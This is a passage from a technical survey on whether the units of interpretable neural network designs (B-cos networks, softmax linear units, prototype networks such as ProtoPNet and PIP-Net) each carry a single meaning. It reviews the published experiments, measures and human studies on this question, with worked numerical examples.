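Bouhsine compared ten neural-matter units, one for each handwritten digit, with ten ordinary linear units. The neural-matter classifier reached 92.38% accuracy and the linear one 92.08%. The neural-matter units' learned weights look more like localised strokes, but this judgement is based on pictures.

Bouhsine also reports a test of "superposition robustness", which reverses the sign of every weight after training. The linear classifier's accuracy falls from 92.04% to 0.01%, because every score changes sign and the highest-scoring class becomes the lowest-scoring. The neural-matter classifier's accuracy falls only from 92.18% to 87.87%, because its formula squares the dot product, so the reversal changes only the distance in the denominator. The test is unrelated to superposition in the sense of storing more features than dimensions.

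In a network that does have superposition, this insensitivity to sign could be a disadvantage, because small trained models often store two features in opposite directions. Suppose a neural-matter unit has weights (1, 0) and e = 0.1. At strength 1, the unit outputs 10 for the feature along its weights and 0.24 for the opposite feature. At strength 10, the outputs are 1.23 and 0.83, so the unit hardly distinguishes the two.

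In another of Bouhsine's demonstrations, a single neural-matter unit responds when exactly one of two inputs is on, which a single linear unit cannot do. With weights (1, −1) and e = 0.1, the unit outputs 0.91 for (1, 0), 0.20 for (0, 1) and 0 when both inputs are on or both are off. But if the two inputs are unrelated features, the unit is polysemantic, because the task requires it to respond to either one.

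In a GPT-2-sized language model (124 million parameters), replacing the usual components with neural-matter ones lowered the validation loss from 4.64 to 4.57. The new model also used a different attention mechanism and no layer normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit. Bouhsine did not measure how many features individual units respond to in either experiment.

### Higher powers in a digit classifier

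Krotov and Hopfield's experiment varied sharpness more widely than most. Their associative memory learned parts of digits when the power n was low and whole-digit prototypes when it was high. The change was gradual, and at intermediate powers the network stored some partial features and some prototypes and used both together. A few partial features remained even at n = 30.

Moderate sharpening improved performance slightly. At n = 2, the error on test images was around 1.6%, in line with the best published results for comparable networks, and every run at n = 3 had a lower error than that. Networks with n = 3 also tended to learn faster. They first fell below 2% error after 158 to 262 passes through the data, compared with 179 to 312 at n = 2. Performance was still competitive at n = 20.

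But Krotov and Hopfield also changed the loss when they raised the power n. They raised each output's error to the power 2m, with m between 2 and 4 for small n but around 30 for n = 20 and 30. At m = 30, an error of 1.1 counts about 300 times as much as an error of 1, so training concentrates almost entirely on the largest errors. Some of the shift towards whole digits may therefore come from the loss rather than from n.

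The range of powers also matters for B-cos networks. The equivalent layer's activation function has power n − 1, so the closest counterpart of B = 2 is n = 3, where the stored patterns were still partial features. The prototypes appeared at powers far above any in the CIFAR-10 sweep. This comparison is only suggestive, because the memory has one hidden layer and doesn't normalise its dot products. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* warns against assuming that the robustness of such memories carries over to other networks with high powers.

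### Rewarding selectivity directly

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, left the formula of the units alone and changed the training objective. They measured each unit's average response to every class and calculated a selectivity index,

(highest class average − mean of the other class averages) / (highest class average + mean of the other class averages)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index, multiplied by a number α, to the training objective, so a positive α rewarded selectivity and a negative α penalised it. The output layer was exempt because its units have to be selective.

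Reducing selectivity often did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3 the index was only 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

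Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested. In ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 25% at a strength of α = 5. Most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs after accuracy had begun to fall, so the drop did not happen because units had become inactive for most inputs.

Training might reduce the penalty just by rotating the network's features away from the units' axes, as in the rotated pair. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. A stronger penalty also lowered the selectivity of these sums, so selectivity had not simply moved from individual units to combinations of units.

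These results seem at odds with the CIFAR-10 sweep, where raising B to 1.25 slightly improved accuracy. But the exponent changes how a unit responds to a match without restricting what it learns to match, whereas this objective rewards units for distinguishing classes even when the task doesn't require it. Leavitt and Morcos found similar results when they applied the objective only to the last three layers, which suggests that most of the damage doesn't come from early layers, where units detect edges and textures that many classes share.

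The experiment doesn't show that units with single meanings would reduce accuracy, because a class is not the same as a feature. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects fur, responding equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses and to no other class. Its selectivity index is 0.5. A unit that responds equally to frogs and trucks only scores 0.8, even though it has two unrelated meanings and the fur detector has one.

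## Direct measurements of single units

To distinguish a unit that detects fur from one that responds to both frogs and trucks, a measure has to compare what activates the unit in different images, regardless of their classes. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied such a measure to the channels of B-cos networks. The channels served as a baseline, since the paper's main aim was a network that explains its decisions through the latents of a sparse autoencoder. A group at Anthropic made the units of language models more selective and asked people whether they could tell what single units responded to.

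### A sparse autoencoder inside a B-cos network

FaCT inserts an SAE after an intermediate layer of a B-cos network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so every class score depends on the latents alone. The SAE processes each image position separately and keeps only the k largest latents there.

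The SAE has no biases, so for a given input it is a linear map, like the B-cos layers around it. This keeps the attribution exact, so each class score is the sum of the latents' contributions, and each latent's activation is the sum of the pixels' contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, an early latent for yellow contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" score. The same calculation works between layers, where a latent for curves contributes 2.9% of the activation of a later latent for wheels.

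Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer that include a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 or 16,384 latents and usually a k of 16 or 32. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points in every case. DenseNet-121 took 108 to 112 seconds to classify 50,000 images with the SAE, compared with 104 seconds without it.

Some latents respond to only a few classes; one for fox heads responds to just two. Others, including one for fur and one for animal eyes, respond to many.

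### How the C² score works

The consistency score in *FaCT*, C², measures the similarity between the things that activate a unit in different images. The unit can be a channel or a latent.

The calculation uses the top 5% of the images that activate the unit, or the top ten if 5% would be fewer than ten. It excludes units that respond to fewer than five images. For each image I, an attribution map A(I) shows how much each pixel contributed to the unit's activation. The map's values are non-negative and add up to 1.

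A second network then describes the highlighted pixels. This is DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, whose feature vectors tend to be similar for similar parts of different objects. Another program enlarges its coarse grid of features to the resolution of the image, and the calculation subtracts the average feature vector of the whole dataset. Averaging the vectors D(I) over the pixels, weighted by the attribution map, gives one description of what the unit responded to:

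E(I) = Σₚ Aₚ(I) Dₚ(I)

The unit's consistency is the average cosine between these descriptions for all pairs of different images, weighted by the unit's activations:

Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)), summed over all I ≠ J

S(I) is the unit's activation on image I divided by its total activation over all images. The C² score is the average consistency of all units minus the consistency of a hypothetical unit with random attribution maps.

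The subtraction matters for methods that find separate concepts for each class. Random maps score 0.0005 when the images come from all of ImageNet, but 0.40 on average when they all come from one class, because photographs of the same class resemble one another. A class-specific concept with a consistency of 0.5 would therefore score only about 0.1 after the subtraction.

A low score does not show how many meanings a unit has. Suppose a unit responds equally often to eyes and wheels, and the cosine is 0.74 between any two images of the same kind and 0 between images of different kinds. With many images, the unit scores 0.37. A unit with one loosely defined meaning gets the same score if its images have an average cosine of 0.37.

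The score also depends on the size of responses, so an exponent can raise it without changing how a unit ranks images. Suppose a unit responds equally often to eyes, at 1, and to wheels, at 0.8, and that similarity is perfect within each kind and zero between them. Its consistency is about 0.51. Raising the responses to the fourth power increases this to 0.59, and raising them to the tenth power increases it to 0.82. The activations of B-cos channels already include any such advantage.

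### Channels compared with latents

In the last block of the B-cos ResNet-50, the channels scored 0.09 and the latents 0.37. The other scores come from the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121 and from a B-cos ResNet-34 trained on CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The SAEs for the CUB model had only 1,024 or 2,048 latents, and accuracy fell by less than 1 point in the two blocks shown.

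| Network and images | Block | B-cos channels | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 3 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-34, birds | 3 of 4 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-34, birds | 4 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

These results are evidence against the expectation that B-cos training gives each channel one meaning. The same activations contain directions that respond much more consistently, but most of those directions don't match single channels. The improvement for birds suggests that finding these directions doesn't require a very large dictionary.

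*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the argument for expecting more from the channels. If B is much greater than 1 and a unit's output is well above zero, the cosine between its weights and its input must be close to 1, so the weights should look roughly like what the unit detects. But standard B-cos networks use B = 2, at which an input of length 10 with a cosine of only 0.5 still produces an output of 2.5. The simplified training calculation also showed no advantage for single features over mixtures at B = 2. The low scores are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show whether a much higher exponent would do better.

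The comparison also favours the latents because there are many more of them and few are active at once. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last block, while the SAE has 16,384 latents, of which only 16 can be active at any position. In DenseNet-121, there are 32 latents per channel. A latent can therefore specialise much more than a channel, which has to help represent nearly every image.

Using the top 5% of each unit's activating images widens the gap further. Suppose a channel has a positive activation on half of 50,000 test images, and a latent is active on 1,000. The top 5% is 1,250 images for the channel but 50 for the latent, so the channel has to be consistent over a much wider range of inputs. The formula narrows the gap slightly because it leaves out pairs of an image with itself. As a result, a perfectly consistent unit has a consistency of 0.9 with ten equally strong images and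 very close to 1 with 1,250.

B-cos channels can also have negative activations, whereas latents cannot. The score uses only non-negative activations, so it cannot show what a channel's negative responses mean. A channel that represents eyes with positive values and wheels with negative ones could still look consistent.

Both channels and latents in these comparisons come from networks with B-cos attributions, so differences in map quality are less of a worry than in comparisons with other methods. DINOv2 is a harder problem. If it represents two curves differently because one is on a snake and the other on a teacup, a curve detector will score badly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that DINOv2's limits for different kinds of concept are still an open question.

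### What people made of the channels

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate units of the B-cos DenseNet-121. They drew 100 latents and 30 channels at random from an early layer, and the same numbers from a late one. For each unit, a volunteer saw the ten images that activated it most, with attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the images showed a single understandable concept. The instructions included a set of images that all seemed to share the colour black, but the maps highlighted only some of the black areas, so black could not be the explanation.

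Volunteers found the latents far easier to interpret than the channels in both layers. This supports the C² results without relying on DINOv2. However, each volunteer saw only six channels, and about four people rated each channel. As with the monkey neurons, the images that activate a unit most strongly can also fail to show a second meaning.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared how each volunteer's ratings and the C² score ranked the late-layer units. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. The researchers note that a study designed to test the score would be more informative.

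The volunteers also rated the latents without attribution maps, and nobody saw both versions of the same latent. Maps helped most in the early layer, with an average gain of about 0.5 points. The average rating rose from 2.0 to 5.0 for one latent for backgrounds and from 1.8 to 4.3 for one for upward-facing curves, according to a presentation by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues. These were among the four largest gains. The researchers also plot the gains for latents that averaged 2.5 or less without maps. Selecting low scorers exaggerates an improvement, because some of them scored low by chance.

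A map can therefore clarify a latent's meaning when the images alone leave it obscure, but it cannot give meaning to a latent that has none, and some latents still received low ratings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues state that a faithful explanation does not guarantee an interpretable concept, and they leave open whether a network without uninterpretable latents could perform as well.

### Selected examples and random samples

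The low scores for random channels seem hard to reconcile with the examples that Böhle and colleagues published from the same type of network. In layer 87 of a B-cos DenseNet-121, they found features that were highly specific to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear, and that responded despite changes in colour, size and pose. Layer 39 had a feature for eyes, and later layers had features for neck braces and parachutes. For the features in layer 87, they showed consistent explanations across more than 30 of the most activating images.

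The features examined came from the directions that contributed most to the network's outputs, so they may not be typical. If one channel in twenty had a clear meaning, a layer with 1,000 channels would offer 50 good examples, while a random sample of 30 would contain one or two on average. Selection by contribution may also favour clear features, since a B-cos unit passes on a stronger signal when it closely matches its input.

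Böhle and colleagues also define a feature direction as the activation vector across all of a layer's units at one position, rescaled to length 1. The examples show that B-cos networks contain specific features, and the latents in *FaCT* confirm this. But because a direction can combine many units, it can be specific even if none of those units is. The random sample is much better evidence of what a typical channel does.

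### Deleting latents

The concept-deletion test checks whether latents with large contributions affect the network's output. It removes latents from the network in order of importance and records how quickly the class score and accuracy fall. A good measure of importance should produce a steep fall. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the test on eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. They compared the B-cos contributions with saliency, which uses gradients, and Sobol indices, which estimate importance by masking random combinations of latents. The contributions produced the steepest fall, especially in earlier layers. The Sobol indices also required more than 32,000 runs of the network for each image, even with a reduced number of masks.

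Deletion tests add information even when the contributions sum exactly to a unit's output, because deleting a feature can change the output by a different amount than the feature contributed. The halfway B-cos unit at B = 2 outputs 1.41 when both of its features are present, and each contributes 0.71. Removing one feature lowers the output by 0.91, to 0.5, because the remaining input is also less aligned with the unit's weights.

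In the early layers, deleting just a few latents that were active on every image caused accuracy to collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these latents store the average activation vector, which an ordinary SAE could store in its biases. A latent that is always active at about the same strength works like a bias because it adds nearly the same vector every time. When the researchers protected these latents from deletion, accuracy no longer collapsed suddenly, and the B-cos contributions still outperformed the alternatives.

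Latents of this kind show that a computation can be traceable without having a clear meaning. Their contributions are exact and large, but an auditor learns almost nothing about a particular image from a unit that responds to everything. The network evidently still needed something like a bias, even with biases removed from its formulas. The researchers had already preferred training runs with fewer latents active on more than 60% of the data, so a less careful selection might have left more of them.

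Latents with clearer meanings can help explain a mistake. When the DenseNet classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, with scores of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball, latents for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both scores. The researchers also used a program to name the latents. It named the one for balls "balls", but the one for sports shirts "rugby" and the one for limbs "flexible", even though the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each.

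An auditor can also rely more on latents that stay stable across training runs. For DenseNet-121, SAEs trained with different values of k had stability scores of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compare these scores with a published score of 0.5 for the same type of SAE trained from different random starts, but the networks, layers and data differed.

### The missing comparison with ordinary channels

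The B-cos design may still help even if B-cos channels score low, because ordinary channels might score even lower. *FaCT* includes channels from a standard ResNet-50, which it explains with an existing method called concept relevance propagation. The latents were more consistent than these channels too. But comparing the B-cos channels with the ResNet-50 channels cannot isolate the effect of the exponent.

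As in the localisation tests, the two networks differ in more than their units. The standard ResNet-50 applies a ReLU at the end of each block, so only the B-cos channels have negative activations. The attribution maps also come from different methods. If one method assigns more credit to the background, the DINOv2 descriptions will mix the object with its surroundings, and the score will change even if the channels are equally monosemantic.

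A controlled experiment would train the same network at several values of B, changing nothing else, and measure randomly chosen channels with the same attribution method. It could also train equally large SAEs on each network to see whether a higher B brings the channels closer to the SAE latents. No published study seems to have made this comparison for B-cos or other cosine-based units. Work on B-cos networks has mostly extended the explanations to new kinds of model, such as the graph networks of Groß and colleagues and the image generators in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*.

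### Softmax linear units in language models

The most direct comparison of single units in sharpened and ordinary networks comes from transformers, with a different kind of sharpening. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the transformer's MLP layers, which process each word position separately. If x is the list of dot products that the units of one layer have computed, unit i outputs

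xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax, which turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1. A unit keeps most of its value if that value is well above the others, and loses most of it otherwise.

Softmax linear units compete with one another, somewhat as units in sparse coding do, although a unit's competitors suppress it even if their weights are unrelated to its own. They do not match templates in the strict sense, because their formula does not measure the angle between input and weights. If two units have activations of 4 and 2, their outputs are 3.52 and 0.24, so a ratio of 2 becomes a ratio of about 15, as it would if each activation were raised to the power 3.9. Doubling both activations raises the output ratio to about 109, which corresponds to an exponent of 6.8, so softmax linear units increase the contrast between strong activations more than between weak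 ones.

The formula penalises a feature that is spread over several units. If two units are both at 4, each outputs 2, so half of the signal is lost. A single unit carrying a signal of the same length would lose less than 1%. This creates pressure during training to align features with units. But the formula doesn't directly penalise a unit for having two meanings. If two features never occur together and each strongly activates the same unit, that unit keeps most of its signal both times.

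Elhage and colleagues asked people to examine randomly chosen neurons without knowing which type of network they came from. The raters quickly found a clear hypothesis for what activated a neuron in about 60% of cases with softmax linear units, compared with 35% in ordinary networks. The gain was smaller in the largest models. Anthropic reports that using softmax linear units reduced performance little, if at all.

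This experiment has the control that *FaCT* lacks. Random selection avoids cherry-picked examples, and blinding prevents the raters from favouring the new design. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that changing how units respond can make more of them understandable. It doesn't show that 60% of the neurons were monosemantic, since the raters may have missed weaker responses.

Competition can also change which inputs rank as a neuron's strongest. Suppose a neuron and one competitor have dot products of 4 and 0 on one text, and 4.5 and 6 on another. The neuron outputs 3.93 for the first text and 0.82 for the second, although its dot product is higher for the second. Ranking texts by output therefore favours those in which the neuron dominates, and these may be the easiest to describe. One reader of the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* raised a broader concern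 that interpretability methods often produce attractive results that convince their inventors, but later turn out to work less well.

Elhage and colleagues found evidence that softmax linear units had made some features harder to see. The units initially reduced performance, so the researchers added layer normalisation after the activation function, which restored it. However, the activation function makes features that are spread over many units very small, and the normalisation can then enlarge them again for the next layer. The researchers concluded that the design may make some features easier to interpret while hiding others, but still considered it worthwhile because they could understand more of the network in practice.

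A search for strongly active units can miss a feature. Suppose that in a layer with 16 units, feature 1 sets one unit to 4 and leaves the rest at 0, while feature 2 sets eight units to 1 and the other eight to −1. Both activation vectors have length 4. When feature 1 occurs alone, its unit outputs 3.14 after the softmax. When feature 2 occurs alone, the largest output is 0.11, and the output vector is a tenth as long as the one for feature 1. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean and rescales both vectors to length 4. The next layer therefore receives the two features at equal strength, but someone looking for strongly active units before the normalisation would find only feature 1.

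## Networks that compare inputs with stored examples

After training, people still have to work out what each softmax linear unit or B-cos channel responds to. Prototype networks are designed to avoid this work by making each template a copy of a real training example that anyone can look at.

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) is the best-known design. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and tested it on the CUB photographs of 200 bird species.

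### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

A convolutional network first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 entries. Each of the 49 vectors describes one patch of the image. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch's. The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and every patch and converts it into a similarity score:

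log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant. A prototype's score for an image is its similarity score with the best-matching patch. For each species, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores, without a bias. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a head prototype of that species with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

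Prototypes respond strongly only to very close matches. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, and a distance of 0.1 halves that score. For vectors with 128 entries, each of which can range from 0 to 1, that distance is a typical difference of less than 0.01 per entry.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the features and prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss includes a cluster cost, which draws at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and a separation cost, which pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of its species. The third stage adjusts the last layer's weights and shrinks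 most of the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move slightly and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be about 14 points, more than twice the score of the woodpecker's head, so the guarantee is weak. In practice, ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the corresponding ordinary network's to 2.9 points above it.

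The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design and make the decision easy to trace, but the third depends on what the network learns. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, but they did not measure how interpretable individual units are.

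### Patches that match but look different

Prototype explanations make sense only if patches with similar features look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people have similar features. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested both conditions on CUB.

In their first experiment, they searched for faint noise that would move a prototype's best match to the wrong place, for example from a bird's head to its stomach. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range, which is too little for people to notice. They tried this on 200 correctly classified images and counted a success if they could move the match for any of the five best-matching prototypes. They succeeded on 99.5% of images when the backbone (the convolutional network that computes the features) was a ResNet-18, and on 93.0% when it was a ResNet-34. Training on images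 with such noise lowered these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

One success in five attempts is a lenient criterion, and few images contain noise designed to mislead a network. In a more realistic second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly JPEG-compressed the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% on test images that followed the same scheme but 44.8% on uncompressed ones. Removing the compression also sharply lowered the scores of the best-matching prototypes, although the birds looked almost the same. The network had evidently learned to use compression artefacts, but the explanations showed only heads, wings and other parts of birds.

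Randomly compressing training images of all species largely solved the problem. Accuracy was then 74.7% on the partly compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one, and the prototype scores were more stable, though not entirely.

### What else lies near the template

Projection ties a template to a real patch, but the backbone determines which other patches are close to it. Suppose a feature vector has one entry that is 1 for a head and 0 for a stomach, and 25 entries that are 1 if the patch is compressed and 0 if it isn't. The squared distance from a template of a compressed head is 25 to the same head without compression, but 1 to a compressed stomach. With ε = 0.0001, the uncompressed head scores 0.04 and the compressed stomach scores 0.69, so the stomach is the better match.

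Suppose that training with random compression reduces those 25 entries from 1 to 0.02. The uncompressed head then scores 4.6, while the compressed stomach still scores 0.69. The picture of the prototype is the same in both cases, but the template means something different because its meaning depends on the space in which the network makes the match.

The same is true of a B-cos unit in a hidden layer. Its weights may closely resemble its input, but that input is a list of activations from earlier layers, and each activation may have several meanings.

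Matching by angle instead of distance doesn't solve this. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a prototype network that uses cosine similarity, and replaced its prototypes with features from photographs of cars. The network still classified birds with 85% accuracy. The similarities to car parts carried enough information to identify the species, although pictures of those parts explain nothing about birds.

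### Evidence from outside the box

ProtoPNet marks the matching part of an image with a box, but the feature vector behind the match can depend on pixels far outside it, because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then changed only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would lower the score most. If the match depended only on the box, its score would stay the same.

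The table shows how far the box moved (100% minus the overlap between the old and new boxes), how much the prototype's score fell, and the network's accuracy before and after the changes, all in per cent. TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree are later prototype networks. All networks use a ResNet-34 backbone unless noted.

| Network | Movement of box | Fall in score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
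|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet with extra training | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG16 backbone | 17.9 | 7.0 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

The extra training covers random parts of some images and penalises the network if its similarity map changes when everything outside the matching region is hidden. This greatly reduced the misalignment without lowering ProtoPNet's normal accuracy. Sacha and colleagues say VGG16 gave better results because its units depend on smaller areas of the image.

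Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet does well because it projects patches onto prototypes, a form of dot product, instead of measuring distances. Removing the special terms from its training loss left it about as robust. Part of ProtoPNet's larger fall in score may come from its formula, which is so steep near a perfect match that an increase in squared distance from 0.0014 to 0.012 lowers the score by about a third. But the movement of the box depends much less on this steepness, and TesNet did better on that measure too. If Sacha and colleagues are right, TesNet's projection gives the more reliable explanation here, even though it is less sharply tuned than a distance-based match.

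### What people learn from prototypes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a network's predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering four kinds of explanation. The methods included GradCAM, which produces heat maps for ordinary networks; BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Participants did not see the class names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

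In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time in this second task. The table gives the results for bird photographs, in per cent. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly.

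| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people choose among four classes, but less than GradCAM's heat maps. People believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, though this was the lowest share among the four methods. Kim and colleagues showed mainly the pairs of matching patches and left out most of ProtoPNet's arithmetic to keep the task manageable. The study therefore tests whether the matches are convincing, not whether an expert could audit the full calculation.

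Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues treated a negative rank correlation as a sign of agreement. They found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, but neither was significant. Their p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what ten data points would give, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

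### Measuring the purity of prototypes

Other researchers measure whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of an object, which they call purity or consistency. *ProtoMask* (2025) includes such a measure. *Tell me why* (2025) applies one to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images with exact labels for every part. It also tests whether a prototype stays on the same part when noise too faint for people to see is added. These measures need images with labelled parts, unlike the consistency score in *FaCT*.

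However, scoring a prototype by the object part it matches can misjudge how many meanings it has. A prototype that responds to red feathers has one meaning, but it gets a low score if it matches a breast in one image and a crown in another. One that responds to both striped wings and compressed wings gets a perfect score despite having two meanings. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the entropy of a prototype's similarity scores across the test images, which is low when only a few images match well, so it measures how narrowly the prototype responds rather than how many meanings it has.

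### Training the space to be consistent

Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced PIP-Net in 2023 to improve the space itself. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, PIP-Net treats each channel in the last layer of its backbone as a prototype and uses regularisation to make the channels interpretable. It has no separate prototype layer. The version in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) has 768 of these channels. At each position in the image, the channels compete for shares through a softmax, much as in softmax linear units. PIP-Net keeps each channel's largest share across the image and combines these shares using non-negative weights, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class.

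PIP-Net learns its prototypes from pairs of altered versions of the same image. If z′ and z″ are the lists of shares for the same patch in the two versions, its alignment loss is

−log(z′·z″)

The first loss is 0 if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype. It is 0.69 if both split the patch equally between the same two prototypes, and it grows without limit as their assignments move towards different prototypes. A second loss penalises prototypes that no image in a batch activates, which stops the network from assigning every patch to the same prototype.

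The alignment loss addresses the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found, but only for the alterations used in training. If these include compression, for example, training pushes compressed and uncompressed patches towards the same prototype.

PIP-Net's alignment loss also allows channels with several meanings. If one channel alone activates on every eye and every wheel in both versions of each image, the loss for those patches is still 0. Classification training might separate eyes from wheels, but only if the distinction helps to tell classes apart. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes without a clear concept. PIP-Net also omits ProtoPNet's projection step, so its prototypes, unlike ProtoPNet's, are not copies of particular training patches.

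### Tracing matches back to pixels

Two designs from 2025 combine stored examples with B-cos layers. These layers let users calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to a match, instead of enlarging a coarse similarity map.

*COMIX* first finds the training image whose final-layer features are closest to those of the test image and uses that image's label as a provisional guess. It then selects the features that carry the most information about that class. For each of these features, it finds the training images with the closest values and counts each image's label as a vote. The explanation shows which pixels produced the feature in the test image and in the training image.

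This reduced accuracy on most datasets. With a transformer backbone, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 74.1% on CUB and from 77.8% to 74.3% on ImageNet, but rose slightly on photographs of cars, from 86.5% to 86.8%. COMIX scored 0.74 on an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the prediction, compared with 0.49 for the best existing method. On the corresponding deletion test, where lower is better, it was slightly worse, at 0.12 against 0.11. The scores for the existing methods come from an earlier paper, so they may have been measured on different networks.

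COMIX compares one number at a time, so a feature with two meanings can produce a false match. If an eye in one image and a wheel in another both give a feature the value 3, COMIX treats them as a perfect match. The pixel maps would reveal the mistake, an advantage over a similarity score alone. In one published example, COMIX correctly identified a Bombay cat using seven training images of Bombay cats and one of a boxer dog. The paper's proof that its explanations are sufficient for the prediction assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional guess, so it doesn't cover this prediction.

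*SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) stores whole images instead of parts. The network, first called WASUP, groups the feature vectors of each class's training images into clusters and keeps the real vector closest to each cluster's centre as a support vector. These support vectors act as the weights of B-cos units. The score for a class is the sum of the test image's similarities to that class's support vectors, plus a fixed bias. For each match, the network can show which pixels in the test image and the stored image contributed to it. Wolf and colleagues prove that these contributions satisfy a standard set of axioms for attributions, such as adding up to the output they explain.

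The axioms do not require a support vector to have a single meaning, and a whole image usually contains several features. If a stored photograph of a dog contains fur and a collar at equal strength, its support vector lies halfway between the two features, like the weights of the rotated unit. The pixel map can show whether the fur or the collar produced a match, but the template represents both.

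## How standard networks compare

B-cos and prototype networks require engineers to change the network. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how readable ordinary units already are and how much researchers can recover from an ordinary network after training.

### Human tests of ordinary image networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used more than 1,900 participants to test how interpretable 767 randomly chosen units from nine image networks were. For each unit, a participant saw the nine images that activated it most and the nine that activated it least, then judged which of two new images activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. In the easiest version, the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's responses.

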